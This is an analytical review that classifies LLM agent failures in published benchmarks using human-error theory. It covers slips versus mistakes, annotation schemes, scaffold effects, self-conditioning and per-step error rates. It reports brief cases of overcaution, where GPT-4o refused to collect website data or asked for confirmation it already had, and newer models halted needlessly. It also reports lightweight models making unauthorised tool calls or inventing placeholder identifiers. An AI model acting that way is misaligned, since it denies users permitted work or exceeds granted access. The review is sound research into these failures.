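All 12 models did better in step-wise cases, where they could see results along the way, than in holistic ones. The share of cases GPT-5 got right rose from 74.5 per cent in holistic cases to 77.4 per cent in step-wise ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 64.1 to 77.3, and GPT-4o's from 19.5 to 57.6. Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones cut GPT-5's holistic score from 77.3 to 55.4 per cent on the cases used for that test, but its step-wise score only from 85.3 to 78.7.

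These are nearly all mistakes in Reason's sense, since the fault is in the plan, though a forgotten constraint might instead be a lapse while the model was writing. The labels don't separate rule-based from knowledge-based mistakes. For example, an impossible order of steps could come from a familiar plan that didn't fit or from fresh reasoning that went wrong.

If an agent scores well on planning but still fails at its tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest looking for the problem in execution. They didn't test this interpretation directly, and it leaves out mistakes that an agent makes after planning. In the date-repair example, "inspect the conversion, find the fault and correct it" is a sound plan, but an agent could follow it, misread the conversion and write the wrong correction.

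Their best evidence on how planning relates to success comes from 200 tasks in τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service work. Models wrote plans, revised them after one round of criticism based on the six error labels, and carried out both versions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision raised the share of correct plans from 43.0 to 83.5 per cent but raised the average reward per task only from 0.62 to 0.69. GPT-4o's share of correct plans rose from 35.0 to 65.5 per cent, and its average reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63.

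The two sets of runs differed only in the revision, so better plans do help. But nearly doubling the planning score made a surprisingly small difference. Execution errors could explain this. Oota and colleagues also found that agents often depart from their written plans, so fixing a flaw in the plan may not change what the agent does. The models also revised their plans to meet the same criteria used to grade them, so the scores may overstate how good the plans were.

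### Leaving a workable path

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has agents act on their plans and work out the steps as they go. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, but an agent can use a tool only after finding it through a search. Each task takes at least five different tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 per cent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1 per cent, GPT-5.4 51.9 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 19.0 per cent.

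Liu, Lin and colleagues examined where failed runs went wrong by checking whether each valid tool call produced a new piece of information needed on at least one workable route to the answer. In a pattern they call irrecoverable drift, the agent made some progress, made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. This pattern accounted for 72.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Across the four models they analysed, the agent made progress again after an unhelpful call in only 3.0 per cent of failures.

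Liu, Lin and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from drift. The 3.0 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it covers only failed runs. An agent that made a useless call, recovered and solved the task wouldn't be counted.

In failed runs, agents' searches had already turned up a helpful tool before 78.0 per cent of their useless calls. In 44.7 per cent of the cases where such a tool was available, it had appeared more than two searches earlier, while most of the useless calls used tools from recent searches. This looks like the human habit of forgetting what is out of sight. But a helpful tool came up again in recent searches after 42.5 per cent of drifts, and agents still often passed it over, so forgetting can't be the full explanation.

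The benchmark can also sabotage a tool that the agent needs. Suppose an agent wants to look up the status of a refund. When it searches for the right tool, it may get one of these instead:

- a tool that returns an error message, such as "endpoint unavailable"
- a tool that appears to work but returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a tool with a related but different function, such as looking up the status of an order

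The sabotage always leaves at least one route to the answer open. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9 per cent to around 30 per cent when only one route was left, and to 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest. Liu, Lin and colleagues attribute the second drop to difficulty with replanning, though longer tasks were generally harder even without sabotage.

Tools that silently returned wrong values did the most damage. After receiving such a value, GPT-5.4 used it as an argument in a later call 55.9 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 75.5 per cent. No agent ever used an error message as an argument, but some kept searching for tools to use with the result that the failed call should have returned. Agents rarely chose tools with a different function, which made up at most 3 per cent of the sabotaged tools they called.

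An agent that passes on a false value is applying a rule that usually works, "the tool returns what its description specifies". The error is therefore a rule-based mistake, much like the Oyster Creek operators' trust in their water gauge. Here "tuna" is a very clear countersign, a sign that the rule does not apply. Knowledge-based reasoning would start with doubting the tool and working out another route.

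Extra turns didn't help much. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points. In failed runs without these prompts, GPT-5.4 mostly gave up, although it had been told that every task was solvable. Llama-3.3-70B usually answered with a wrong value, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until the run ended.

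### Missing knowledge, wrong inference and ambiguous requests

Failure reports often put different kinds of errors under one label. *SWE-Compass* (2025) uses "Requirement Misinterpretation" for choosing the wrong files, misjudging a problem's severity, missing its root cause and failing to understand how the system's parts work together.

Suppose that the database in the date-repair example stores times in UTC. If the agent hasn't read this anywhere, it lacks knowledge. If it has read it and still concludes that the stored dates are wrong, it has made a bad inference. And if the user asks for "the right date" of an event that falls on Monday in London and Tuesday in Tokyo, the request is ambiguous. The agent might write the same code in all three cases, but documentation would supply the missing knowledge, while only the user can say which city's date they want.

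The bad inference fits Reason's category best, provided the agent was working the problem out and not applying a stock explanation. He also seems to count missing knowledge, judging by his example of a junior doctor who didn't know that kidney disease calls for a different dose. The example is slightly odd, since the doctor gave the usual dose because nothing seemed strange, rather than devising a plan for a strange situation. This could just as well be a good rule misapplied.

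An ambiguous request isn't itself an error by the agent, but it can lead to one if the agent guesses when it has reason to ask. Sun and colleagues tested something similar by giving models impossible tasks that they should have declined. GPT-5 declined 80 per cent of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40 per cent of those with essential information missing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72 and 19 per cent. A model can find a contradiction in the text, but it has to work out what the task needs before it can notice that something is missing.

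*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checks whether individual claims in coding agents' reasoning are true and whether they affected the patch. This can show that an agent relied on a false claim. To explain why the agent believed the claim, one would still need to check what it had read by that point.

*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) separates failures to work out what a software request implied from failures of planning and coding. Missed requirements were the largest group for most combinations of model and scaffold, at 24.5 to 46.0 per cent of runs, compared with 5.5 to 17.8 per cent for planning failures. The kind of failure also depended on the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 40 per cent of the problems in both Codex and Claude Code, two scaffolds for coding agents, but it missed requirements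 in 26.4 per cent of runs in Codex and 40.5 per cent in Claude Code. In Codex it more often understood the request but failed to implement or verify the solution.

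## What annotated agent failures show

Reason's *Human Error* is usually cited for the figures that about 61 per cent of human errors are skill-based, 27 per cent rule-based and 11 per cent knowledge-based. These are shares of all errors, not error rates. The skill-based share is large partly because people do so much routine work, so it is compatible with Reason's claim that people are more likely to fail at unfamiliar problems.

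Most studies of agents count failed runs rather than individual errors. Researchers collect failed runs, and then people or a language model assign causes to them. Several errors in one failed run may therefore count only once, and errors in successful runs usually don't count.

### Five collections of failures

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) tested three agent frameworks on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. The frameworks are ready-made scaffolds that divide planning, coding and running the code among several roles. Each framework attempted every task once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-4o mini, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. The three researchers read the logs separately, then discussed them and agreed on 19 causes of failure, grouped under planning, execution and response generation.

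These phases don't correspond to mistakes and slips. In one task, an agent had to count the functions documented on a web page. Its code counted every HTML tag of a certain type, assuming that the page used this tag only for functions, but pages like that also use it for navigation and definitions. Lu and colleagues classified the failure under execution. By Reason's definition it is a mistake, because the code did what the agent intended but the agent's assumption about the tag was wrong.

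*AgentDebug* introduces a benchmark of annotated failures from simulated household chores, general research questions and online shopping. Its labels name the part of the agent that failed: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system.

The best-known taxonomy for teams of agents is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to the summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it comes with more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks and has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates for the modes, including 11.8% for disobeying the task's instructions, 9.1% for verifying a result wrongly, 7.4% for straying from the task and 6.2% for stopping too early. The paper presents these as rates in its own trajectories, but they appear to be the ones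 that Cemri and colleagues published for MAST, so they may not be an independent measurement. The label for stopping too early covers both agents that lost track of a step they had planned and agents that wrongly believed they had finished.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The agents were changing flight bookings, handling retail orders, managing files, looking up medical records and answering questions from a customer database. The researchers broke each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed. They sometimes split a single tool call in two. For instance, they separated judging whether the airline's rules allow a reservation change from making the change, because an error in the judgement needs a different remedy from an error in making the change. This distinction is very close to the one between a mistake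 and a slip.

The largest collection is *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, with around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks. Its three categories are action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome.

None of these studies sorted its failures into slips and mistakes, so the last four columns below show how the published categories fit Reason's definitions of the two. For Aegis, the columns also include counts of the 53 GPT-4.1 failures that Song and colleagues break down by type.

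| Collection | Material | Probable slip or lapse | Probable mistake | Undecidable | Not an agent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 104 failed runs | Syntax errors, answers in the wrong format | Unsuitable or unrealistic plans | Wrong parameters, repeated failures, too many rounds | Missing software packages |
| *AgentDebug* | Failures on three benchmarks | None clearly | Planning | Memory, reflection, action | System |
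| MAST | More than 1,600 traces | None clearly | Failing to ask, wrong verification | Disobeying the task, wandering off it, stopping early | Lost history, if the scaffold dropped it |
| Song and colleagues | 53 GPT-4.1 failures | 14 | 13 | 21 | 5 |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | About 10,000 trajectories | None clearly | Evaluating the outcome | Action–plan, monitoring | None clearly |

In the 14 probable slips in Aegis, the agent had the right data but compared, averaged, looked up or sorted it wrongly. In one, it collected all the handling times for a set of customer cases but averaged them incorrectly. When Song and colleagues gave the model only the data it needed, it consistently got the answer right. So the model could do the calculation, which is a condition for calling the error a slip. They attribute the error to distraction by other material in the agent's input.

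Some of the 14 could still be mistakes rather than slips. The poker agent that Wang studied also had the right numbers and the right rule, but its error was a mistake because it reasoned its way to the wrong move.

The 13 probable mistakes are failures to find information. Ten come from the medical tasks, where the tool returned only part of a patient's record by default and agents often acted as if they had all of it. Those agents did what they intended, but their intentions rested on a false belief, though one could fairly blame the tool for leaving out records without warning.

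The 21 undecidable cases include seven departures from the user's instructions, four broken domain rules and three file operations in the wrong directory. The directory errors are much like Norman's mode errors, which he called slips and which look like mistakes by Reason's test. The remaining seven are runs in airline and retail tasks that hit a limit on turns or tokens. A limit shows where a run ended, not what went wrong in it. The five cases in the last column hit the limit in the customer database, where one tool returned up to 200 or so records and the agent had to write them all out again to pass them to the next tool. (Song and colleagues checked that every task was solvable within the limits, so an unforgiving reader could count these against the agent too.)

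Slips make up 26 per cent of the 53 failures on this sorting. That share would fall to zero if the calculation errors and all the undecidable cases were really mistakes, and rise to 66 per cent if all the undecidable cases were slips. The counts are also a little uncertain. In their text, Song and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of GPT-4.1's retail failures to processing tool output, but in their table they attribute only five of 11, or 45 per cent, to it.

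### Where an invalid tool call belongs

Researchers who agree about what happened in a run can still classify it differently. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the failures of four models across several benchmarks. Its "decision-level" errors are output that the scaffold can't parse, calls to nonexistent tools or with invalid parameters, and faulty reasoning. Its "execution-level" errors are running out of steps, context or time.

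In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide failures into reasoning, control flow and action, and put incorrectly invoked tools under action. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) treats a call the software can't parse as a system-level error, separate from errors in how the agent handled the task.

Whether invalid calls are classed as decision-level or action failures can reverse a study's main finding. In UniACE, 37.8 per cent of the failure labels for DeepSeek-V3.2 were for unparseable output and 31.8 per cent were for faulty reasoning. Both count as decision-level under Zhu and colleagues' headings, which puts at least 69.6 per cent of the model's labels there. If we class invalid calls as action failures, as Bi and colleagues do, only the 31.8 per cent for faulty reasoning is left. Someone who took "decision-level"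 to mean "mistake" would conclude from the higher figure that DeepSeek-V3.2 fails mainly through bad judgement, although its most common problem was unparseable output.

The faulty reasoning category also mixes slips with mistakes. Zhu and colleagues define faulty reasoning as a formally valid action that is logically inconsistent with the goal. If an agent needs to edit utils/time.py but edits utils/timer.py, the edit fits that definition whether the agent's plan named the wrong file (a mistake) or the right one (a slip).

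The category closest to a slip is Bi and colleagues' *action mismatch*, in which an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning. To detect it, they give a language model the purpose of the previous step and the tool call that followed, and ask whether the two match. But they also ask whether the action advances the task. An agent that carries out a bad plan perfectly may not advance the task, so this second question could lead the model to report some mistakes as mismatches.

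### Which error in a run counts

A single run may contain several types of error. Suppose the date-repair agent makes a slip by leaving a bracket out of a tool call, then corrects it after seeing the error message. It then makes a mistake by wrongly deciding that the database is at fault. While rewriting the storage code, it forgets to convert the existing records, which is a lapse because that step was in its plan.

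An annotator who codes every error records one slip and one mistake, while one who codes only the first error records just the slip. Song and colleagues would record just the mistake, because they ignore errors that an agent corrects without affecting the outcome. They give corrected command syntax as an example.

This rule makes sense for finding out why tasks fail, but it leaves out the slips that agents catch. If agents correct slips more often than mistakes, as people do, the rule could greatly reduce the share of slips. Suppose an agent makes 61 slips and 38 mistakes, which are Reason's proportions for people, and corrects 90 per cent of the slips and 30 per cent of the mistakes. About six slips and 27 mistakes remain, so slips fall from 62 per cent of all errors to 19 per cent of the uncorrected ones. The correction rates are invented, but the example shows why the shares in a collection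 of failures can't be compared directly with Reason's.

Bi and colleagues also argue against labeling the first error, though for a different reason. They say that Who&When, an existing set of 184 annotated trajectories, typically marks the first step where a potential error arises, and that capable agents often repair such errors before they do harm. They look instead for the *decisive* error, the one whose later effects best explain the failure. For *AgentRx*, people similarly marked a "critical failure step" by hand in each of 115 failed runs.

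The decisive error is harder to identify than the first error because someone has to judge what would have happened without it. If the agent had diagnosed the date bug correctly, the forgotten conversion would not have mattered. But if the team wanted to change the storage code anyway, the conversion might be the error they care about.

Labelling one error per run also hides errors that come later. After Song and colleagues changed the tools to make information easier to find, GPT-4.1's failures to find it in the medical tasks fell from ten to zero. Four medical runs then failed by hitting the resource limit, which none had done before. In retail, failures to follow the user's instructions rose from zero to three as other failures fell. They rose because more runs got far enough for that failure to show, not because the model had become worse at following instructions.

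(Not every dataset of failures can be used for counting. To build one of theirs, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and inserted errors into them. That gives them errors with known positions and types, but how common each type is in the dataset reflects their choices and not how often agents make it.)

### How far annotators agree

Cemri and colleagues used a language model to apply the MAST labels at scale. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that this annotator reached 94 per cent accuracy against experts and an agreement score of 0.77 (1 is perfect), which is good for judgements of this kind.

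Experts don't always agree well with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, four expert annotators had an agreement score of only 0.398 on a category called grounding, which covers errors such as stating a count without confirming it. To apply the category, an annotator has to decide whether an agent had established something before relying on it, which seems a lot like deciding whether the agent had a sound basis for its plan.

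Language models also sometimes assign different causes to the same failure, as *MAESTRO* (2026) found when it gave several models the same final response from a multi-agent system and the same correct answer. This isn't very surprising, because it's hard to tell from a final response how the system arrived at it. About three-quarters of the failures in that study were plausible but unusable answers that raised no error message. Bi and colleagues gave models more information, but even the best model they prompted directly, GPT-5.1, was right in only 18.15 per cent of cases on their attribution datasets.

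The human checks in UniACE don't settle this problem for its failure shares. Zhu and colleagues had people check 300 runs, and their default judge agreed with those people at 0.95. But that agreement was about how to score the output, which is much easier than deciding why an answer is wrong.

A small sample of failures can be enough to find the broad categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) took random samples from 3,211 failed runs to see how many were needed to find its categories. Fifty runs were enough to find all 17 of the broader categories and about 81 per cent of the 26 detailed ones. Finding 99 per cent of the detailed ones took 2,000 runs. By this standard, 104 failures are enough to find the main types of failure, though not the rare ones. Estimating how common each type is takes a larger sample than finding it.

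None of these figures measures how well annotators agree on whether a failure was a slip or a mistake. Two annotators can agree that an agent stopped too early without knowing whether it intended to stop.

### Whether stronger models make different errors

Some evidence supports the expectation that slips of format will disappear as models improve, leaving mistakes as a larger share of the remaining failures.

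*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,638 tool-using tasks with simulated users, many of them vague, hostile or likely to change their minds. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 37.3 per cent of the time. A language model then analysed every failed run from four representative models. Calling tools in the wrong order was the most common failure overall. Wrong arguments and unauthorised calls occurred mainly in lightweight models, which pasted the user's words into arguments that needed an exact identifier, or made up a placeholder.

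The scoring may explain part of this result. To succeed, an agent had to leave the system in the right state, make all the required calls and follow rules about their order. An agent that booked a room without first checking whether it was free would fail even if the booking was correct. The rule is reasonable, because next time the room may be taken. But a benchmark that checked only the final state would record fewer ordering errors from the same runs.

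Yang and colleagues attribute the ordering errors to overconfidence, which would make them mistakes. If an agent had planned the lookup but skipped it, the error would be a lapse, and the label doesn't distinguish lapses from mistakes.

*MASLab* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, with a method in which the model first has to recruit a team of agents in a set format. Failures to produce the format made up about 22 per cent of errors on a set of hard science questions and 57 per cent on mathematics problems, and the rest were wrong answers. The mix of errors therefore depends heavily on the task, even for one model.

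The results don't follow a steady trend as models get larger. In UniACE, unparseable output made up 16.9 per cent of the labels for Gemini 3 Flash and 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and neither is a small model. Invalid tool calls made up 12.9 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 13.6 per cent for Qwen3-235B. In Aegis, the agent had lost track of its directory in 23 per cent of file-handling failures for GPT-4.1, 29 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 10 per cent for o3. This fits the expectation, but each percentage represents only a few runs.

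Shares of failures are also a poor measure of improvement. In Aegis, failures to follow the user's instructions were 40 per cent of GPT-4.1's file-handling failures and 89 per cent of o3's. This could mean that o3 failed to follow instructions more often, or that it had stopped making most of the other errors. The planning benchmark by Sun and colleagues also gives rates, which show the second effect. GPT-5 broke explicit constraints much less often than GPT-4o, yet constraint violations made up 51 per cent of its error labels, compared with 31 per cent of GPT-4o's.

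A more capable model can also introduce failures of its own. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o failed 56 of its 102 runs and GPT-4o mini only 48. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a valid plan and then stopped to ask the user for a confirmation the task had already given, or refused to collect data from a website. Yang and colleagues found something similar in much newer models, which tended to halt or ask for clarification when they could have worked out the missing detail. These are mistakes of judgement, and a model that barrels ahead doesn't make them. (It makes others, such as changing a booking it should have checked.)

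The claim that bad plans replace malformed calls is plausible when comparing very small models with large ones. The failure counts don't establish it among leading models, and studies that use different benchmarks and labels can't be compared to establish it either.

### Faults outside the model

Some failures that these studies record as agent failures begin in the scaffold or the environment. Lu and colleagues found runs that failed because a software package was missing. In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues moved existing benchmarks to one shared scaffold, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent. They think the main reason was that the original scaffold made models write their actions as plain text and often failed to parse them. On a set of retail tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2 to 20.0 per cent in the original set-up but trailed it by 28.7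 to 55.7 per cent in the shared one.

These changes make it hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for a malformed call. If the same model writes valid calls in one scaffold and invalid ones in another, it has the skill, and the required format is at least partly responsible for the errors. A human-factors engineer would likewise look for a fault in the design of a control panel if trained operators kept pressing the wrong button.

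The scaffold can also affect what looks like the model's judgement. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to identify the headmistress of the school attended by the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team. In the original scaffold, it made three searches, found the coach, and gave up with 17 steps left. It answered "I do not know", the exact wording the prompt specified for when it didn't know. In the shared scaffold, the same model with the same search tools found the school and the right answer.

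A reviewer who read only the first trajectory would probably record a mistake, since the agent stopped when another search would have helped. The comparison shows that the model was able to continue, but not which feature of the scaffold mattered. Zhu and colleagues point out that the two scaffolds also differed in how they presented past steps, handled errors and ended a run.

The environment can also cause failures that are even harder to see in a score. In one task, the agent had to name the current headmaster of a British school. The school's website blocked the agent's requests, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to confirm the name from other sources. It answered correctly when given a saved copy of the pages, so this failure should not be classed as an agent error.

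Another question asked for the richest billionaire in China in April 2025. The live search returned an out-of-date snippet naming Zhong Shanshan, and the agent repeated it. Zhu and colleagues correctly treat this as a fault in the retrieved content, but the agent also didn't check the snippet against the date in the question. Like the water gauge at Oyster Creek, an out-of-date search result can be a fault in the environment and also prompt a rule-based mistake, so a scheme that allows only one cause per failure will leave out one of them.

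## Are agents most reliable at routine work?

Collections of failures can't show whether agents are most reliable at routine work, because they leave out the steps that went right. Answering the question requires error rates, like the human error rates that safety engineers have compiled over several decades.

### Human error rates at the three levels

*Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) takes human error probabilities from three databases used mainly in the nuclear industry. It sorts the tasks into Rasmussen's levels, gives a range of error probabilities for each level in each database, and averages the end points.

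| Database | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.0001–0.005 | 0.0001–0.05 | 0.001–1 |
| SRS-HRA | 0.00003–0.005 | 0.003–0.03 | 0.003–0.3 |
| NARA | 0.0001–0.006 | 0.001–0.02 | 0.006–0.2 |
| Average | 0.00007–0.0053 | 0.001–0.033 | 0.003–0.5 |

The error rates follow the order Reason described, but their ranges overlap. A task that people get wrong four times in 1,000 would fit any of the three levels. He and Söffker conclude that the levels track error probability only roughly. The data come from surveys of skilled operators, site visits and expert advice, and SRS-HRA relies partly on expert judgement. Some of the numbers are therefore estimates by people who may already have expected routine work to be safer.

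A more serious problem is that the way tasks were classified partly produces this order. He and Söffker assigned each task a level using the dimensions in Reason's table, one of which is the ratio of errors to opportunities. A high error rate therefore counted as evidence that a task was knowledge-based, and they then found that knowledge-based tasks had high error rates.

Their appendix gives examples from THERP's list of failures to follow a plant's administrative rules. They class failing to start a check that is due every shift (probability 0.001) as skill-based, failing to carry out a scheduled task such as a weekly test (0.01) as rule-based, and failing to use a checklist properly (0.5) as knowledge-based. But skipping a checklist doesn't involve reasoning about an unfamiliar situation, and Reason would call it a lapse or a violation. Even more oddly, He and Söffker class returning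 to an indicator light within a minute of an interruption as skill-based, with an error probability of 0.001, and responding to it after more than a minute as knowledge-based, with a probability of 0.95.

The summary ranges also leave out some entries that don't fit them. The appendix lists communication errors (0.05) and accidentally activating a control (0.03) as skill-based, but both are far above the top of the skill range.

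Despite these problems, humans are probably still most reliable at skill-based work, less reliable at rule-based work and least reliable at knowledge-based work. In NARA, a completely familiar and highly practised task has an error probability of 0.0001, carrying out an analysis has 0.03, and interpreting a complex pattern of alarms has 0.2. The descriptions are enough to assign these tasks to levels, and the order would stay the same even if any one figure were wrong by a factor of five. The exact boundaries between the levels are much less reliable.

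### A routine task with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurement of routine work by language models. It tests how long a model can keep carrying out a plan when it has nothing to work out for itself.

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57. The model is given the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any error is very likely to be one of execution.

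Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both could do a single step almost perfectly. Malformed answers were not the main cause of the mistakes.

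The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Self-conditioning

The models also became less accurate per turn as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early error doesn't make every later turn count as wrong. Either the growing length of the conversation or the models' earlier mistakes caused the decline.

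The researchers separated the two by rewriting the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations of a text, since a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

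Larger models solved only the problem with length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually improve at a task with practice. But their study had no human group, and someone who has just found several errors in their own sums might well get flustered and make more.

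Qwen3 models with thinking (extended reasoning) switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Or they may have ignored the earlier errors, since their reasoning traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input also helped non-thinking models. Asking models without this reinforcement learning to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

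Other studies have found related behaviour outside arithmetic. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered hard science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation, and more than three-quarters of their errors repeated one of those answers. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. In a follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), however, the model was less likely to repeat its own failed move when the full record of that move was kept than when it was deleted, though it still often did so.

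The effect may also depend on what the model has to keep track of. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite of Sinha's result when a single family of models, run without thinking, tracks a counter that only goes up by one.

How much self-conditioning matters in real agent work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated agent failures for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 48 per cent of failures in household tasks, 33 per cent in online shopping and 20 per cent in research questions looked similar to self-conditioning. An agent with a fixed wrong belief would also repeat its mistakes, so these shares are probably best read as upper limits.

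### From task length to error rate

A simple formula connects the length of task a model can complete with its error rate per step. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error. The probability that it gets *H* steps right in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times, or *p*^*H*. If we want it to succeed with probability *s*, the longest task it can manage satisfies *p*^*H* = *s*. Taking logarithms gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

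H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. So an agent can be very reliable at each routine step and still fail most long routine tasks.

The same formula turns a reported task length into an error rate:

error rate per step = 1 − p = 1 − s^(1/H)

Sinha and colleagues gave the leading reasoning models a different version of the task. Each model received all the words at once and had to give the final total in a single answer. The researchers looked for the longest list that the model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

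| Model | Steps | Required success rate | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 80% | 0.0001 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 80% | 0.0005 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 80% | 0.0006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 80% | 0.0019 |
| Qwen3-32B, one word per turn, no thinking | 15 | 50% | 0.045 |

(The threshold matters. The study uses 50 per cent elsewhere, and applying that to GPT-5 would give 0.0003, three times too high.)

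GPT-5's rate is near the bottom of the human skill range of 0.00007 to 0.0053, and the rates of the other three reasoning models are also within it. Qwen3-32B's rate is more than eight times the top of the range.

The range for skill-based errors may be the wrong comparison, however. In He and Söffker's classification, arithmetic errors are rule-based and have a probability of 0.01 to 0.05. By that standard, Qwen3-32B does about as well as a person, and GPT-5's error rate is about a hundredth of the lowest human figure. The difficulty of the sums behind the human figures isn't given, so this comparison is also rough.

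The conversion also assumes that accuracy is constant, which Sinha and colleagues found to be false for models without thinking. Qwen3-32B's error rate of 0.045 is an average over the first 15 turns; the model was nearly perfect on the first step and did worse later. The true average is probably a little higher, because accuracy had fallen below 50 per cent before the 15 turns were over.

The assumption that models never repair an error is doubtful for the reasoning models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that on some tasks where step-by-step computation helps, reasoning models recover from errors two to three times as often as ordinary ones. The implied rates for GPT-5 and the others therefore count only the errors that remained in the final answer. These rates are also imprecise, because the researchers ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times.

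These results don't cleanly separate the effect of thinking from the effect of model size, because GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B differ in both and did different versions of the task. Comparisons within one version are cleaner. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't add up more than six numbers in one answer at the required accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, could add up more than 100.

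### Long tasks and newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the running-sum test on 2026 models. Newer studies of long tasks involve less routine work.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88 per cent of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74 per cent. This modest gap grew over six segments. Sonnet passed all six in 47 per cent of its runs, nearly three times GLM's 16 per cent. The formula predicts almost the same result for Sonnet, since 0.88 to the sixth power is 0.46. But a segment can include many commands and some diagnosis, so a 12 per cent failure rate per segment can't be compared with the human figures for a single routine act.

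Counting individual actions would not solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Dividing the errors in such a run by its length would make an agent look more reliable per step the more it floundered. Sinha's task avoids this problem because every word is exactly one step.

Agents can stay efficient over long runs. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of web agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5 per cent on hard tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5 per cent with a limit of 200, and it made progress about as efficiently in the longer runs. Some of its remaining failures look like lapses in simple work. Asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it compared hotel rates for 140 steps and never wrote the summary the user had requested.

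By contrast, *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short tasks, though its score fell much less when it worked inside the Codex scaffold. Few people would call building such worlds routine, so this result is better evidence about the effect of task length than about the effect of practice.

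### What is routine for a model

Adding up a list of numbers is dull work for a person, but it is routine for a model only if its training included a lot of similar work.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that a model's training would affect its performance even on tasks with only one correct answer. Language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, so they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text than when it is an unlikely one, even though the procedure for finding it is the same. The probability of the question should matter too, but less.

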